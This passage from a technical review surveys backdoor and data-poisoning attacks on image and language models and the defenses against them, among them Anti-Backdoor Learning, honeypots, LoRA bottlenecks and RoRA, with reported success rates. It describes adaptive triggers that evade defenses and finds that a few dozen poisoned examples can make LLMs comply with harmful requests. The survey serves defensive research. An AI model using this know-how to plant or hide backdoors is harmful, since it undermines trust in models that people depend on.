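Anti-Backdoor Learning kept this attack's success rate below 4% when 0.2% of the training data was poisoned. At 0.4%, the attack succeeded 19% to 51% of the time, depending on the number of targets. At 0.6%, or 300 images, it succeeded 62% to 77% of the time with two, eight or ten targets. The defense may have worked at the smallest fraction because the model had learned the backdoor only weakly. A drawback of the attack is that it relies on wrong labels, which a person could notice.

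Attackers can also vary the trigger. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024), which has the same lead author as *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, put up to ten different triggers into one dataset. At a 10% poisoning rate, most of them worked in the same model. None of the removal methods tested fully eliminated any of the ten, but Anti-Backdoor Learning is not among the methods the paper names.

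The honeypot has faced a broader set of adaptive attacks, adapted from *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022). Tang and colleagues used the trigger sentence "I watched a 3D movie" and measured attack success in percent:

| Change to the attack | Undefended | With honeypot |
|---|---|---|
| Use as little poison as possible while keeping success above 90% | 90.1 | 7.6 |
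| Leave the correct label on half of the triggered examples | 93.9 | 18.3 |
| Use three random words of the sentence in training, the whole sentence later | 100 | 10.2 |
| All of these | 91.2 | 24.9 |

The combined attack tripled the success rate of the plain sentence trigger, but the honeypot still stopped three attempts in four. The 2022 attacks were designed to make poisoned and clean examples look alike inside a model, not to fool a classifier on its first layer. An attacker who knew about the honeypot could look for a trigger that depends on meaning, such as a topic or an opinion, which the lowest layers may not represent. The results for style and sentence structure suggest that the honeypot is weaker against such triggers.

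Two other tests illustrate the attacker's difficulty. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) separates examples by how much their loss falls. Its adaptive attacker optimised a trigger so that the loss on poisoned and clean examples would fall at the same rate. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time without the defense and 1.4% with it, probably because a trigger tuned on the attacker's network didn't behave the same way on the victim's. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) tested triggers with random positions and opacity. Many poisoned images escaped detection, but most of these carried only a faint trigger.

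### Newer honeypots and larger models

Zhu and colleagues adapted the honeypot to image models trained from scratch, where poison and clean data are more entangled than in a pretrained model. They add a shallow branch that runs directly from the input to the final classifier. Extra loss terms push this branch and the main network to disagree, and keep the branch learning as it did in the first epoch, when it mostly learned the trigger. After training, they remove the branch and keep the main network.

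On CIFAR-10 with 10% poison, this reduced the success rates of five attacks to between 0% and 1.33%, and accuracy on clean data was 90.37%, less than a percentage point below undefended training. When any one of the method's four extra loss terms was removed, an attack that slightly warps the image succeeded more than 80% of the time. Zhu and colleagues expect that triggers with more complex meanings could still get past the shallow branch.

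Nobody appears to have tested Anti-Backdoor Learning or the original honeypot on a large generative language model. Low loss might reveal some of the poison in such a model's training data, as it would have in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*.

*Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a related difference in learning speed. Earlier work had separated the slow and rapid variations in the function a model learns, and found that models learn backdoors faster than clean tasks. The defender computes each example's gradient at the model's output layer, keeps the slowly varying part, sorts the examples into two clusters and deletes the smaller one. On question-answering data for Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, the filter found almost all the poisoned examples and reduced average attack success to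 zero. But if the data are clean, it still deletes the smaller cluster and so discards good examples, as a fixed isolation rate does.

Unlearning itself can work on large models if the defender has the right examples. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) trained poisoned language models to describe their own triggers and then unlearned those triggers, which cut the success rates of five backdoors to between 0% and 5.10%. When the defender instead used an optimiser to search for triggers, it often found the wrong ones, and the backdoors still worked 36% to 100% of the time.

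Even with the right examples, gradient ascent teaches the model that the attacker's label is wrong without teaching it which label is right. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) cites recent evidence that the trigger can then make the model predict a different wrong class. If the attack success rate counts only the original target class, the defense would still look successful.

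## Does limiting what a language model can fit keep backdoors out?

Pretrained language models often learn their task before they learn the trigger, so a defender can try to prevent the model from learning the trigger by training for fewer epochs, lowering the learning rate or restricting the trainable parameters. This works well against rare-word triggers in small text classifiers. However, models often still learn triggers that alter a whole sentence, and large generative models have learned backdoors from a few dozen examples in a single epoch. If the backdoor is already in the weights that the defender downloads, the same limits help preserve it.

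### The task first, then the trigger

In *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) trained RoBERTa on poisoned film reviews. In the first stage, which they call moderate fitting, clean accuracy rose, and the model represented negative reviews with a trigger much like other negative reviews. In the second, which they call overfitting, the triggered reviews split off into four clusters, one for each of the attacker's trigger words. In *Maximum Entropy Loss, the Silver Bullet Targeting Backdoor Attacks*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023) saw the same order in BERT, a similar model, with 10% of the reviews poisoned.

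A simple linear model shows how this order can arise. Suppose that the labels are +1 and −1, and that a task feature has the value a on positive examples and −a on negative ones. The trigger has the value b on a fraction q of the examples, all labelled +1, and is absent from the rest. Training starts with all weights at zero, so every example pushes equally hard at first. Ignoring the small effect of the false labels, the task feature's weight grows in proportion to a and the trigger's in proportion to qb. Each feature affects the output by its weight times its value, so the task is ahead if

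$$a^2 > q\,b^2$$

With 5% poison, the trigger has to be about 4.5 times as strong as the task feature for the model to learn it first. But the clean examples contribute smaller gradients as the model fits them, so the model eventually learns the trigger too, and the defender has to stop training before then.

### A bottleneck for the whole model

Plain LoRA and adapters, which are small trainable layers inserted into a frozen model, both gave little protection against backdoors in tests by Zhu and colleagues. LoRA restricts the update to each frozen weight matrix W to a product BA, where A has only r rows and B only r columns. Zhu and colleagues attribute the weak protection to LoRA limiting the rank of each matrix's update separately, so that the updates together can still fit both the task and the trigger.

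They therefore generate all the trainable numbers from a single source:

$$V_{all} = P_2\,\sigma(P_1 e)$$

V_all contains every number in the LoRA matrices or adapters, e is a trainable vector, P₁ and P₂ are trainable matrices, and σ is a nonlinear function. The product P₁e is the bottleneck, and its length ranged from 1 to 256.

Even with a bottleneck of one number, this formula can produce any set of weights that plain LoRA can, because P₂ has its own trainable row for every number in V_all. But a narrower bottleneck slows training, because fewer entries of P₂ contribute to each weight's change at each step. It therefore probably works much like a lower learning rate, which is another of the paper's three limits. The third is training for fewer epochs.

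### Which triggers the limits stop

The best results were against a rare-word trigger. When Zhu and colleagues narrowed an adapter's bottleneck from 32 to 4, attack success on film reviews fell from 97.15% to 8.11%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.51% to 93.68%. Since the model also misclassifies about 6% of clean reviews, many of the remaining successful attacks may be ordinary mistakes.

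Other triggers were much harder to stop. The table gives attack success in percent on the same film reviews, with clean accuracy in brackets. The bottleneck tests used LoRA, and the others trained the whole model.

| Limit | Inserted sentence | Biblical style |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck of 32 | 100 (94.6) | 86.0 (94.7) |
| Bottleneck of 4 | 98.4 (94.0) | 61.5 (94.0) |
| Bottleneck of 2 | 65.1 (92.4) | 58.8 (92.6) |
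| Bottleneck of 1 | 42.2 (92.8) | 60.9 (91.4) |
| 10 epochs | 99.9 (94.9) | 86.2 (94.2) |
| 1 epoch | 35.2 (90.8) | 61.8 (93.8) |
| Learning rate 0.00002 | 100 (94.8) | 86.2 (94.2) |
| Learning rate 0.0000005 | 60.8 (91.6) | 42.2 (91.8) |

A trigger based on sentence structure succeeded 42.11% of the time at a bottleneck of one when the attacker poisoned 10% of the data, and 65.90% of the time at 20%. For the rare-word trigger, raising the poison fraction from 2.5% to 12.5% increased success only from 10.20% to 14.47%. On news articles, training for fewer epochs or at a lower learning rate did little against the sentence-structure trigger, probably because, according to the paper, restructuring changes the text so much that the model learns the trigger easily. In the linear model, such a trigger has a large b.

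The four other defenses in the paper's comparison, including Onion, did worse against the sentence, structure and style triggers, which still succeeded more than 80% of the time. But the comparison uses the narrowest bottleneck against the inserted sentence and the lowest learning rate against the biblical style. A real defender doesn't know which trigger to expect, so they have to choose one setting for all of them.

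Like trimmed losses, these limits can also keep a model from learning legitimate data that is rare in the training set. In another test, Zhu and colleagues mixed 464 news articles into 6,920 film reviews and trained one model on both tasks. Narrowing the bottleneck from 32 to 1 lowered accuracy on the news articles from 95.42% to 71.21%, but on the reviews only from 94.56% to 92.20%.

### Why other models learn the trigger first

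Anti-Backdoor Learning unlearns the examples a model fits fastest, so it relies on the model learning the backdoor before the main task. Its designers trained their image networks from scratch. Zhu and colleagues instead took VGG16, pretrained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. With a patch trigger and a low learning rate, the network mostly learned to recognise the objects during the first few epochs. Stopping after five epochs at that rate cut attack success sharply but also reduced accuracy somewhat.

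Pretraining probably explains the difference, because a pretrained network already has features that distinguish objects. In the linear model, pretraining raises *a*. A network with random starting weights has no such features, so the trigger is the easier shortcut.

A pretrained model doesn't always learn the task before the backdoor. When the attacker blended a faint pattern over the whole image, neither fewer epochs nor a lower learning rate stopped the backdoor in the same pretrained network. In the tests behind the honeypot defense, the order of learning differed between the lower and higher layers of RoBERTa.

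A defender who wrongly guesses whether a model learns the task or the trigger first can do harm. Unlearning the fastest-learned examples can damage task performance in a model that learns the task first, and stopping training early in a model that learns the trigger first keeps the backdoor and lowers accuracy.

### Does low rank help on its own?

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, compared plain LoRA with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. Their theory starts from how training on one example changes the output for another. For a single layer with inputs x and x′, the effect of the first training step is proportional to

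$$\text{full fine-tuning:}\;\; x'^{\top}x \qquad\qquad \text{LoRA:}\;\; x'^{\top}A^{\top}A\,x$$

LoRA trains two matrices, A and B, and every input passes through A first. A normally starts random and B starts at zero, so the first step changes only B. If the layer has 1,024 inputs and the rank is 8, 1,016 input directions have no effect on that step. With the usual starting values, the other eight have about a third of their normal effect.

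The paper argues that a trigger therefore has fewer directions in which to differ from the clean task, but that random false labels distort the simpler model more easily. Mathematically, it shows only that LoRA responds less to all data, clean or poisoned, in an idealised, infinitely wide network. The opposite predictions for the two attacks rest on a less formal argument about whether the poison's gradients should align with the clean ones.

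The experiments mostly support both predictions. Liang and colleagues trained BERT-large on six language tasks with two possible answers each, comparing LoRA at rank 8 with full fine-tuning. The backdoor attacker added a short string of punctuation to some examples and changed their labels. LoRA did up to 30% better than full fine-tuning on inputs containing the string, though on one task the two were about equal. When the attacker flipped labels at random, LoRA lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning, and the gap widened as the share of false labels grew. Raising LoRA's rank from 4 to 512 made the model more vulnerable to the backdoor and less vulnerable to flipped labels.

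Four further attacks gave mixed results. Accuracy on inputs with a style trigger was 85.51% for LoRA and 75.34% for full fine-tuning. A clean-label attack did little damage to either, and a trigger in the instruction reduced both to around 50%, about the same as guessing.

In these tests, LoRA's learning rate was ten times that of full fine-tuning. The lower rate may have made full fine-tuning less likely to fit random false labels, so LoRA's rank may not explain the whole difference.

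These results are compatible with plain LoRA's failure in the 2022 tests, because a method can resist backdoors better than full fine-tuning and still fail to stop most of them. The amounts of poison also differed, with one test by Liang and colleagues using only 0.15% and Zhu and colleagues using up to 20%.

Low-rank training seems to protect generative models only slightly. Liang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on instructions of which 2% were poisoned to make it comply with harmful requests. LoRA lowered the success rates of three backdoors from 90.91% to 84.85%, from 92.93% to 88.89% and from 86.87% to 84.85%. These percentages fit a test of 99 prompts, which would make the differences six, four and two prompts. *Poison with Style* (2026) tested a backdoor that makes a code-writing model insert security flaws, and found that it became more effective as the LoRA rank rose from 4 to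 32. A low rank may therefore weaken a backdoor, but *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that attackers can reliably plant one through poisoned data even when the victim trains only a LoRA update.

### A few dozen examples can be enough

Moderate fitting relies on poison being a rare pattern that the model learns late. If rarity caused the delay, adding clean data should protect the model. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents can backdoor language models of very different sizes, which suggests that it doesn't. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. In a separate test, GPT-3.5-turbo learned to answer in German when it saw a trigger.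 Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes.

The model saw each example only once in these tests, so training for a single epoch doesn't by itself keep backdoors out. A lower learning rate gave limited protection. When Souly and colleagues reduced GPT-3.5-turbo's rate to a sixteenth, the attacker needed 90 poisoned examples instead of 20. Gradually lowering the rate during training made little difference when the poison was spread evenly through the data. It did weaken attacks whose poison all came at the end, but shuffling a dataset spreads an attacker's examples throughout it.

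Both findings can be true, because a model can learn the poison late and still need only a fixed number of poisoned examples to do so. In the linear model, the poison fraction affects whether the task or the trigger is learned faster early in training. Once the model has fitted the clean examples, they barely counteract the poisoned ones, and how well it learns the trigger depends mainly on how many poisoned examples it has seen.

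The attacker's goal may also be very simple. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) added a trigger word to harmful requests and paired each with the one-word answer "Sure". The training data contained no harmful answers. After one epoch with about 50 such examples, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters gave harmful answers to around 80% of new requests with the trigger, compared with less than 15% without it. The number of poisoned examples needed was about the same for an 8-billion-parameter model and for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5-turbo also learned to reply "Sure", but wrote nothing more. The Llama models could already produce harmful text, so they only had to learn when to start. A limit on capacity would have to be very tight to prevent that.

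Clean-label poison can also work in small models. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) added the phrase "tell me seriously" to 181 of the positive training reviews (5%) and kept their correct labels. After training, FLAN-T5-small, which has 80 million parameters, classified 99.23% of negative reviews as positive when they ended with the phrase. The model could already classify most reviews correctly before this training, but that didn't prevent it from learning the trigger.

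None of these three papers tested the bottleneck, which might raise the number of poisoned examples an attack needs. In RoBERTa, the bottleneck resisted rare-word attacks that used roughly 170 to 860 poisoned reviews, which the model saw ten times each. However, Zhu and colleagues did not test an attacker who expected their limits. Their results suggest that such an attacker would choose a trigger that changes the whole text and add more poisoned examples.

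### Backdoors already in the downloaded weights

A defender may also download a model that already contains a backdoor and fine-tune it on clean data. In that case, limiting how far the weights can move during fine-tuning protects the backdoor.

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, analyse this case for a linear classifier. LoRA leaves the poisoned weights W in place and adds an update ΔW multiplied by a scale s. The correct label beats the attacker's on a triggered input if

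$$s \;>\; \frac{\rho_{bd}}{\rho_{eff}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{pre}}{\sigma_\Delta}$$

σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of W and ΔW, meaning the most that each can stretch an input. ρ_bd measures how strongly W favours the attacker's label when the trigger is present, as a share of the maximum possible. ρ_eff measures how strongly the update favours the correct label, after subtracting the most that the trigger could take away, and it has to be positive.

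If σ_pre is 20 times σ_Δ, ρ_bd is 0.5 and ρ_eff is 0.25, the scale has to exceed 40, while a common LoRA setting is 2. In the models that Luong and Chen measured, σ_Δ was far smaller than σ_pre. One reason is that the downloaded model may already do the task well. A poisoned BERT trained on one set of reviews scored 86% on another without any fine-tuning, so it had little left to learn from the clean data. Increasing the scale after training eventually disabled a backdoor in LLaMA, but a scale of 128 also reduced clean accuracy.

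Their remedy, RoRA, changes LoRA in three ways:

1. During training, the defender randomly drops 10% of the frozen weights' contribution, so the update has to learn more of the task itself.
2. A penalty discourages the update from using the same directions as the frozen weights, where the trigger may have its effect.
3. After training, the defender scales up each layer's update until its largest singular value matches that of the frozen weights.

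The table shows the attack success rate (%) after fine-tuning on clean data. Each cell lists the rates for full fine-tuning, LoRA and RoRA, in that order. Before fine-tuning, every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time.

| Model and trigger | Film reviews (SST-2) | Product reviews (CR) | Grammar (CoLA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, rare word | 77.6 / 99.7 / 7.5 | 43.2 / 92.6 / 2.7 | 99.6 / 100 / 4.9 |
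| BERT, sentence | 68.2 / 100 / 10.5 | 27.7 / 84.2 / 1.5 | 100 / 100 / 60.1 |
| RoBERTa, rare word | 13.8 / 99.7 / 6.5 | 46.1 / 99.9 / 7.3 | 99.9 / 100 / 5.7 |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 9.4 / 87.1 / 17.1 | 20.3 / 98.8 / 4.8 | 98.3 / 99.8 / 74.9 |
| LLaMA, rare word | 33.7 / 100 / 2.3 | 99.6 / 100 / 4.4 | 100 / 100 / 30.2 |

RoRA's clean accuracy in these tests ranged from 3.0 points below LoRA's to 3.4 points above it. RoRA clearly did better than LoRA on both kinds of review. The grammar results are harder to interpret, because inserting the meaningless word "mn" can make a sentence ungrammatical. If the attacker's target label was "unacceptable", as the dataset's usual numbering suggests, some of the recorded attack successes were correct answers.

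The dropout rate affects how well the defense works, but clean accuracy is a poor guide for choosing it. When Luong and Chen used a dropout rate of 5% instead of 10% on LLaMA, the rare-word attack still succeeded 54.13% of the time, although clean accuracy was high at both rates. They leave adaptive methods and very large models to future work. The formula suggests that an attacker targeting RoRA would try to plant a backdoor with a ρ_bd as close to 1 as possible, because once the two singular values match, the remaining condition is that ρ_eff exceeds ρ_bd.

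Liu and colleagues go further and make the model temporarily forget how to classify. The defender trains it on clean data to maximise the entropy of its predictions,

$$-\sum_{c} q_c(x)\,\log q_c(x)$$

where q_c(x) is the probability of class c. Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely. The defender stops once the average representations of two classes are close enough together, then retrains the model normally on clean data. On film reviews, this reduced a rare-word backdoor in BERT from 99.89% to 19.45%, compared with 94.52% for ordinary fine-tuning. Across six attacks, average success was still about 45% on film reviews and 17% on news articles. When only a tenth of the clean data was available, accuracy on film reviews fell from about 91% to between 84% and 87%.

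The same experiments show that the two situations call for opposite changes to the learning rate. In ordinary fine-tuning on clean film reviews, raising the rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 reduced the inherited backdoor's success from 94.52% to 56.75%, but Zhu and colleagues had to lower the rate to keep a new backdoor out. A defender who trusts neither the weights nor the data therefore can't solve both problems by adjusting the learning rate.

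Clean data that directly contradict the backdoor are more effective. When Souly and colleagues trained their German-answering GPT-3.5-turbo on at least 100 German questions with English answers, the trigger's success rate fell below 30%. Similar training reduced it almost to zero in a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The defender has to guess what the backdoor does, but not what triggers it.

Attackers can also distribute the LoRA update itself. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* notes that public sites host hundreds of thousands of these files and that users often merge them into a model after only a quick check. Low rank may help the defender, because it confines the backdoor to a small part of the model. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) cut attack success from 60.4% to zero by removing a single direction from each part of a poisoned update. The repair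 also worked when they used harmless polite phrases to find the direction, without knowing the trigger.
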